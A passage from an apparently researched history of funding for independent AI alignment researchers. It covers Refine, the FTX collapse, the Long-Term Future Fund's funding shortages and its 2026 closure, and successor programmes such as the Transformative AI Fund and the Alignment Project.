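Adam Shimi, by then at Conjecture, objected to this kind of training. He thought alignment needed many different approaches because none of the existing ones looked sufficient. He argued that a newcomer who learns the field from an established researcher also learns that researcher's way of seeing the problem, and may find it hard to imagine a very different one. He saw SERI MATS as an accelerated PhD that would produce more researchers for existing agendas but few new agendas.

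Like him, the MATS organisers called the field preparadigmatic. They recruited mentors with different agendas so that if one agenda failed, the others would not fail with it. Participants were still choosing among existing agendas, however. One participant in the trial later recalled it as more open-ended than the programmes that followed, so MATS may have narrowed as it grew.

Shimi announced his alternative, Refine, in April 2022. It was a three-month programme for people who wanted to develop their own conceptual research, and it offered housing, travel and about $3,000 a month after tax. Conjecture hosted it and the LTFF funded it. Shimi would act as a generalist mentor, criticising participants' ideas without steering them towards his own. He also rejected some common beliefs about entry requirements, such as the need to master mathematics or read all the earlier work.

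The first cohort met from August to October 2022, initially in France. Four of the five participants came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia, a rare mix in a field centred on California and England. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed their weaknesses with Shimi, and dropped or developed each one. Byrnes, Hubinger, Wentworth and two other researchers agreed to judge some of the results.

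In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (November 2022), Shimi scored the programme zero out of five because no participant had a radically different agenda of their own, as he had wanted. Two were pursuing their own ideas, though not radically different ones. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

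He blamed himself for three things. He had advertised mainly on sites for effective altruists and LessWrong readers, so the applicants were similar and included no linguists or sociologists. He had not selected strictly enough for people who could come up with ideas, revise them, tolerate the hardships of working alone and start immediately. He also thought he should have begun with exercises, an overview of existing research and a determined search for gaps in everyone's understanding of the problem. The participants came to understand the problem deeply, but too late to get the most from his advice.

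Refine's participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum and met many researchers, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Two of them soon received LTFF grants of $50,182 and $30,000 for independent research. Shimi's target was very demanding for three months. Wentworth had worked on alignment for about a year before his first grant, and Byrnes had blogged for longer before his.

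The result also bears on Shimi's objection to MATS. His participants had no mentor with an agenda to pass on, yet those who settled on research directions still chose fairly familiar ones. This suggests, though only weakly with five people, that recruiting from the same few communities can narrow a field as much as mentors do. Shimi seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. He later said that reaching people with very different backgrounds was the one thing he did not expect MATS to take over from Refine. He thought this might be done by PIBBSS, a programme that brought in researchers from other disciplines. The LTFF had given PIBBSS $180,200 that June, but it too had trouble attracting social scientists.

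Shimi did not run a second cohort. MATS was doing well and seemed open to some of his ideas, and he thought his own research at Conjecture was more neglected than training. He had also come to distrust the goal of training people in the hope that they would find new directions. He argued that this left the hardest question, what needs doing, to the next generation, and that there might not be time for that if powerful AI was coming soon.

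### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund stopped functioning two weeks before Shimi published his retrospective. FTX ran out of money in early November 2022 and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff resigned together and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Anyone who had left a job because of such a promise now had to find another income. People who had already been paid might have to return the money, because a bankruptcy court can order recipients to do so.

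The collapse also threatened organisations that employed former independent researchers. Conjecture's launch announcement that April, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, had listed Bankman-Fried among several investors.

People who had never dealt with FTX were affected too. The LTFF's managers raised their standard at the end of 2022 because there was less money overall for the projects they cared about. Bergal and colleagues estimated that under the new standard they would have refused 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier. If the 90 individual alignment grants of 2022 scored like the rest, they would have refused about 25 of them. The fund listed 19 decisions in November and only three in December, though holidays may explain part of the drop.

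Applications averaged 90 a month in early 2023. Some probably came from people who had lost FTX money, but there's no way to tell how many, because the number of applications had already doubled before FTX collapsed and public interest in AI was growing.

The managers also began to doubt their earlier spending. In February 2022 the fund had paid $200,000 to three people building Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. Linch, who had recommended the grant, still thought the team was good, but by June 2023 he was unsure how valuable the grant had been. By then, the fund would have found it much harder to replace the $200,000.

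Habryka wondered whether the fund should pay substantially less and accept losing some talented people, so that grantees and projects could better withstand the next shock. But he thought growing concern about AI might bring in new donors, and he had not made up his mind. Bailey, writing about his grant around this time, could not say how the collapse would affect newcomers' chances, but he advised them to apply anyway, since an application took only an hour or two.

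## 2023–2026: scarcer grants, and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July 2023, about as much as it had spent each month that spring. They hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. Meanwhile, they put on hold roughly 40 per cent of the grants that cleared their bar, which they had already raised after FTX collapsed, starting with the lowest-rated. Bergal, who planned to step down as chair by the end of October, expected to make several of the held grants after the fundraising. She warned that the bar would now vary more and depend more on individual donations.

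### What applicants ran into

Applicants on hold may not have known it. In a comment on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, the forum copy of the managers' report, a reader who had just talked to an applicant unaware of the measure asked whether the fund had told those affected. The median wait for a decision was 29 days, and the managers generally gave rejected applicants no feedback. Linch and calebp (2023) admitted both faults in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, which asked for donations to the LTFF and its sister fund for the effective altruism community, and said they wanted to cut the wait to about two weeks. A month's wait for a renewal is a sixth of a six-month stipend, so a researcher has to reapply before there is much to show.

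Part of the trouble was that Open Philanthropy had stopped guaranteeing the fund any money. Instead, it offered to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Both organisations wanted more distance from each other. The LTFF's managers aimed to spend $6.2 million in those six months, and expected about $700,000 from ordinary donors, which the matching would turn into $2.1 million. To cover the remaining $4.1 million, they asked the public for another $2 million, and Open Philanthropy's matching would supply the rest.

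By 13 September they had $1.1 million in donations and firm promises, or $3.3 million with matching. That paid for about $550,000 of grants a month, a little over half the target. Linch thought the fund was no longer very short of money for that period but could still make good use of more.

Some of the people waiting had just trained in the field. Oliver Habryka explained that many MATS participants had applied to continue the research they had started there, and that their applications were urgent and better than usual. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who worked on testing AI models, had just read a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund was on course to pay for.

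Parikh, who posts on the forum as calebp, guessed that $100 in August was worth as much to the fund as $140 three months later. A commenter doubted this, arguing that most of the grants were salaries for six to twelve months, so the fund could pay half now and half when the large donors gave. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, thought that promising to pay later would cause many problems. One is that a researcher who gives up a job for three months of guaranteed pay takes a much bigger risk than one who gives it up for six.

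*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023) reports that grantmakers had for years told Wentworth they had more money than good projects, and that this had reversed within a month or two. He concluded that upskilling grants now made much less sense to funders, and that applicants might do better by asking for less. One reader thought the shortage began with the collapse of FTX. In this reader's view, FTX's money, and the hope of it, had drawn people in and started projects, and when it vanished they all applied to the remaining funders at once.

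Another reader compared the two main funders' AI safety grants in 2022:

| | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 53 | 135 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |
| Total | over $70 million | about $5 million |

The reader suspected that a small grant takes about as much work to assess as a large one, so a known organisation might get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the LTFF. Somebody else answered that it mattered more whether the grantmakers knew the applicant, and that unknown people did best by asking for a small grant as independent researchers. The LTFF, which made these small grants, was running out of money.

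### Hobbhahn's case for organisations

Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that the field was relying on independent research to hide a lack of jobs. He had recently founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and said that this biased him. He called independent research a temporary solution for a small subset of people. He thought almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk, and in his experience women were less willing to than men, though he had not studied this. He also thought most people work better in a team. Grants were also hard to get in 2023.

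He estimated that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable applicants as places. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high figure counts people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He had no solid method, and based the estimate on Apollo's own applicants, who he thought could have staffed a handful of new organisations, and on the people he had seen other employers turn down.

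As a remedy, he proposed that funders offer a standard starter package. Up to five people would get $100,000 to $300,000 each, covering salary, computing and an office, to work together for about a year. They would not need their own research agenda at first. They could repeat or extend other people's experiments, or take on work that larger organisations wanted done. If the group failed, its members could apply elsewhere with a year's experience. He thought the field would lose little by this, because most of these people would otherwise not be working on safety.

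The obvious objection is that new organisations need experienced people to run them, and those were scarce. Hobbhahn replied that fairly junior people could be decent mentors, especially if they had managed teams in another industry, and that many of the best potential mentors worked in large laboratories, where they had little reason to train outsiders. His claim about junior mentors is optimistic. The Alignment Forum's reviewers had shown how easily capable people misjudge work outside their own subject, and a beginner in Hobbhahn's kind of group would get most of their guidance from someone only slightly ahead.

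Ajeya Cotra, who had run Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety since November 2022, replied that she wanted to spend more but had nobody working for her. She had spent her first few months on applicants who had lost FTX funding, and expected one colleague to join in October. She had put off an open call for applications because she could not have read them. She also set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to retrain or do a PhD, because new organisations with young founders had often led to complications.

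An LTFF manager gave a similar answer. Even if the fund's income doubled, he expected it to pay for more independent researchers and keep supporting existing grantees before it backed most new organisations. So both funders agreed with Hobbhahn that there was unused talent, but still found it easier to pay individuals. A grant to one person is small and ends by itself, and nobody loses a job if it fails.

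Another commenter feared that every new organisation added a place where dangerous findings could leak or people could fall out, and wanted new teams to sit inside existing organisations. Someone else had held the same view until people at those organisations told him that growing was much harder than it looked. Large groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes hurt the reputation of the others.

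The most useful reply came from a data scientist with a background in neuroscience, who had led a team in industry before a small LTFF grant helped him move into alignment. After a year and a half of independent research, he had applied to many organisations and been rejected by all of them. He was "sick of trying to work entirely on my own with no colleagues" and was thinking of taking an ordinary part-time job just to have a team. He later added that Hobbhahn's post had led to a good position, so a chance comment on a website had found him an employer after his applications had failed.

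Linch and calebp had conceded part of Hobbhahn's case a month earlier. Among their reasons not to donate, they wrote that giving to funds like theirs subsidises a community of people living on small grants, some of whom might do more good at a technology company, in government or at a university.

Earlier in the year, a researcher at FAR AI, a safety organisation, had made the point about careers more bluntly, saying that two years of independent research with nothing to show for it look bad on a CV, whereas even a mediocre PhD ends with a title. He knew of no other field in which beginners worked alone without supervision. Someone brought up Einstein, who did his best early work outside a university, but Einstein already had his scientific training, so he is a better precedent for Wentworth than for a beginner on an upskilling grant.

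### Three years with no conditions

If six-month grants make people chase quick results, funders could pay for longer and require less. In a later discussion about MATS, several people wanted funders to give very able young researchers a basic stipend for one to three years, with no plan required and little evaluation. They wanted these researchers to find new approaches to the central problems of alignment, which they thought hardly anyone was working on.

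An organiser of MATS, who also recommended grants through Manifund, doubted that this was the best use of money even if he had plenty of it. He thought young researchers also needed mentors, a way to find out whether their ideas were good, people to support them, and sometimes access to the most advanced models. He said that paying a bright young person for three years without a fixed plan sounded a lot like funding a PhD, and offered to consider applications for PhD funding. A PhD student with a relaxed supervisor has time to try two or more risky ideas, and the supervisor wants the student to succeed.

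His opponents replied that the supervision was the problem. One thought a PhD would suit this purpose only for students who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their funder and adviser. He looked at a list of professors open to work on AI risk, recognised about a dozen, and guessed that one or two would really support a student who was exploring. He also objected to a fellowship that required applicants to specify their proposed research in technical detail, arguing that funders wanted ideas nobody had had yet, which nobody could specify.

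Another participant thought a PhD could make sense for the student, because it was one of the few ways to get secure money for several years. But he thought a funder who wanted new approaches would be paying for an environment that rewards publishable results on familiar questions. He preferred a mathematics department to a machine learning one, and would have accepted a supervisor who agreed at the start that publication did not matter.

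Neither side had much evidence. Adam Shimi's Refine came closest to a test and fell short of his hopes, but it lasted only three months, and the advocates of long stipends were asking for up to three years. Richard Möhn, who kept changing subject for four years, better supports the organiser's side. Wentworth best supports the other side, though he learned a great deal before he applied and got unusually close attention from senior researchers on the forum.

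In December 2024 Wentworth explained why he thought so few people worked on the hard problems. He compared the field to a drunk who searches for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. In his view, newcomers find no way into the hard problems and move to easier ones where they can get results. Those results bring recognition and attract more newcomers, who assume the easier work is what the field is about. He wanted to recruit people with roughly the technical skills of a physics postdoc, who would have a better chance of making progress on the hard problems.

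The argument about public money in the comments on Wentworth's 2023 post had been about the same fear. One commenter would rather have had no funding than government funding, because he thought the average researcher in a field, not the best one, decides which work becomes popular. If a government put $100 billion into alignment, he argued, people with useless projects would soon make up 90 per cent of the field and set its standards. Cancer research survives this because clinical trials eventually show what works, but alignment has no such trial. Another commenter answered that even a wasteful system achieves more than a few hundred hobbyists, and that alignment was still smaller than linguistics. For a field that small, the reply seems right about money in general, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's later complaint that a small field can drift to easy problems too.

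### The fund's last years

The fund kept going, but by late 2024 its managers were moving money from people at the start of their careers, whom courses and cohort programmes now served, to people who were mid-career or already had some training. More than two thirds of the participants in a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund afterwards, and many of their applications were competitive. Ordinary independent research was often a borderline case. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a list of lightly fictionalised applications that the managers had only just accepted or rejected, begins with a request for a six-month stipend to continue independent AI safety research.

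Some of this work was on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break up the activity inside a larger one into separate features, many of which a person can name. In EA Funds' *May 2023 to March 2024*, Linch counted the work on these by independent researchers and by Anthropic among the most meaningful advances of 2023, while noting that he was no expert. A senior figure in the field who read a draft strongly disagreed, and thought Anthropic's work far more valuable because it gave enough evidence for others to build on, while the independent work, published at around the same time, did not. Linch found this plausible but could not judge it, another case of the fund's managers being unable to assess research they were paying for.

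The managers' best argument for continuing the fund was independence from the AI companies. Safety teams at those companies did a large share of the technical work, and people who hope to work at a company may hesitate to criticise it. Other large funders often had donors who had invested in the same companies. Chan added that a lack of LTFF money was probably sending more people to Anthropic. He said some people he knew wanted any job close to safety that offered a little security, and were interviewing even for teams that made the models more powerful.

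People had seriously discussed closing the fund as early as January 2022, assuming another organisation would take over its small grants. Nearly three years later, most of the proposed replacements had come to nothing.

### The closing

The LTFF's managers announced the end of the fund on 11 August 2026. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates the launch of the fund's successor to the same day. Since 2017 the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000.

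In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh gave his reasons for the closure, and noted that other managers might not share them all. Many other funders now made grants for technical research, career changes and policy, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them. He also thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop deep views about the field, because grantmakers spend little time on research or building organisations. He admitted that small grants, the LTFF's speciality, do benefit from people who concentrate on them.

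Parikh's last reason bears directly on independent researchers. Grants to individuals were among those that caused CEA the most legal difficulty, along with grants to companies and to work close to politics. They took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to what CEA could handle. CEA had become more closely involved by then. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* had announced that the two would leave their shared parent charity as a single organisation, with a target date of 1 July 2025. Parikh called the friction a matter of his own preference, and understood that CEA was working to reduce it.

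The managers also retired the name. Parikh thought the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team should not inherit its reputation, good or bad.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. The old managers were to direct roughly $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had just started. The other $0.9 million was a seed grant for the fund's successor. Lightcone Commons uses a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators rank the projects, each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. The first round was to distribute $15 million to $25 million from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others, with later rounds about every three months. Individuals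 can apply. The managers had already forwarded open LTFF applications where applicants allowed it, so those applicants did not need to reapply.

Habryka was thus helping to allocate the old fund's money on his own new platform. Lightcone waived its 5 per cent fee on that money, which would have been $140,000 on the full $2.8 million. A commenter welcomed the waiver but saw conflicts of interest as a bigger problem, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Readers had raised the same objection to the April 2019 grants. The commenter repeated an old reply to it, that such conflicts are inevitable and acceptable if everyone recognises them.

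Small donors lost Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund as well as the LTFF. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that its fund had relied on these two grantmakers since 2023 and that both were closing.

### What a person without an institution can apply for

The Transformative AI Fund is the LTFF's direct replacement. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, it accepts applications from individuals at any time and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. Applicants don't need an introduction, but as with the LTFF, they have to find any supervision elsewhere. The fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and was hiring a second full-time grantmaker, whereas the LTFF relied on part-time managers. This should help with slow replies, although Lundin warned that they would be slower at first. He promised quarterly public reports, starting before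 the end of 2026.

Independent researchers have reason to be cautious about the new fund. Its seed grant would have covered about a month of the LTFF's spending at the 2023 rate, so the fund depends on raising more money. Lundin is also mainly interested in new organisations. He thinks the field has plenty of courses, fellowships and upskilling grants to find and train people, but too few organisations for them to join. Hobbhahn had said much the same three years earlier. Someone who wants a year to think alone is still eligible, but is no longer the kind of applicant the fund is designed for.

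MATS is still open to people with no institution and gives them a mentor. Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships for outsiders, mentored by their own staff. These programmes solve the problem that Möhn described, but they are hard to get into. One 2026 estimate put the acceptance rate of many research fellowships below 3 per cent, and the number of people who would complete one that year at 2,000 to 2,500. Even half that number would be many times the roughly fifty people who worked mainly on safety in 2018, and most of the fellows will need somewhere to go when their fellowships end.

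A fellow at a company is not independent in the sense that mattered in 2019. The mentor helps choose the research question, the company owns the models, and a fellow who hopes for a job there has a reason to be agreeable. But the fellow can run experiments that an outsider can't.

The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research around the world in subjects including complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. OpenAI announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it was contributing $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, to the project's fund of more than £27 million. Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million, and some also get computing resources and expert support. The low end of that range is several times the LTFF's median grant of 2022, so the programme would suit an established theorist or a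 small team much better than a beginner who needs six months' rent.

OpenAI uses "independent" to mean outside the leading laboratories, so the term covers salaried professors and their research groups as well as Wentworth. More funding for independent research may therefore not reach anyone who works without an employer.

OpenAI's stated reason for paying is close to the case Wentworth made in 2021. The company accepts that laboratories have no special advantage in many kinds of conceptual work, and that today's main methods may not scale, in which case the field will need ideas from outside the laboratories. It also says that its money does not influence the selection and only allows the institute to fund more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. That is a safeguard for the current round, but a weaker one for later rounds, because applicants know that OpenAI supplied about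 a fifth of the money and could decline to do so again.

The same doubt applies to philanthropy. Parikh wrote that other funders were working out how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Those employees may well want critical research, and they would not employ the researchers they funded. But in 2019 an independent researcher could take the LTFF's money without thinking much about AI companies, and by 2026 a good part of the available money came from those companies or from people they had made rich.

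### Where some of the independents went

Alex Turner's grants grew the most. After several awards of about $30,000, the LTFF approved $220,000 in 2023 for a year's full-time work. Habryka still disagreed with Turner's choice of directions, as he had in 2019, but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner had got more than Habryka thought possible out of approaches Habryka expected to be fruitless, and Habryka wanted to reward people who showed him he was partly wrong. Turner later joined Google DeepMind.

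The LTFF granted Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of how learning systems could be safe, $100,000 to cover half her pay for two years. MIRI paid the other half. Habryka had engaged little with the theory and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on references and on her comments elsewhere. The fund had used the same method in 2019, when its usual grant was less than a third as large.

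Wentworth was still doing grant-funded research in 2025, with David Lorell as a collaborator. Steven Byrnes, with his job at Astera, has come as close as any of them to the tenure that Evan Hubinger wanted for people with a good record. Shimi went to Conjecture, Jay Bailey joined the British government's AI safety task force, and Möhn apparently moved into administrative work in the field.

These people's careers are easy to follow because they or a funder wrote about them. The 2021 rule that let grantees opt out of public reports makes the rest harder to trace. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the LTFF's 327 grantees asked for no public report.
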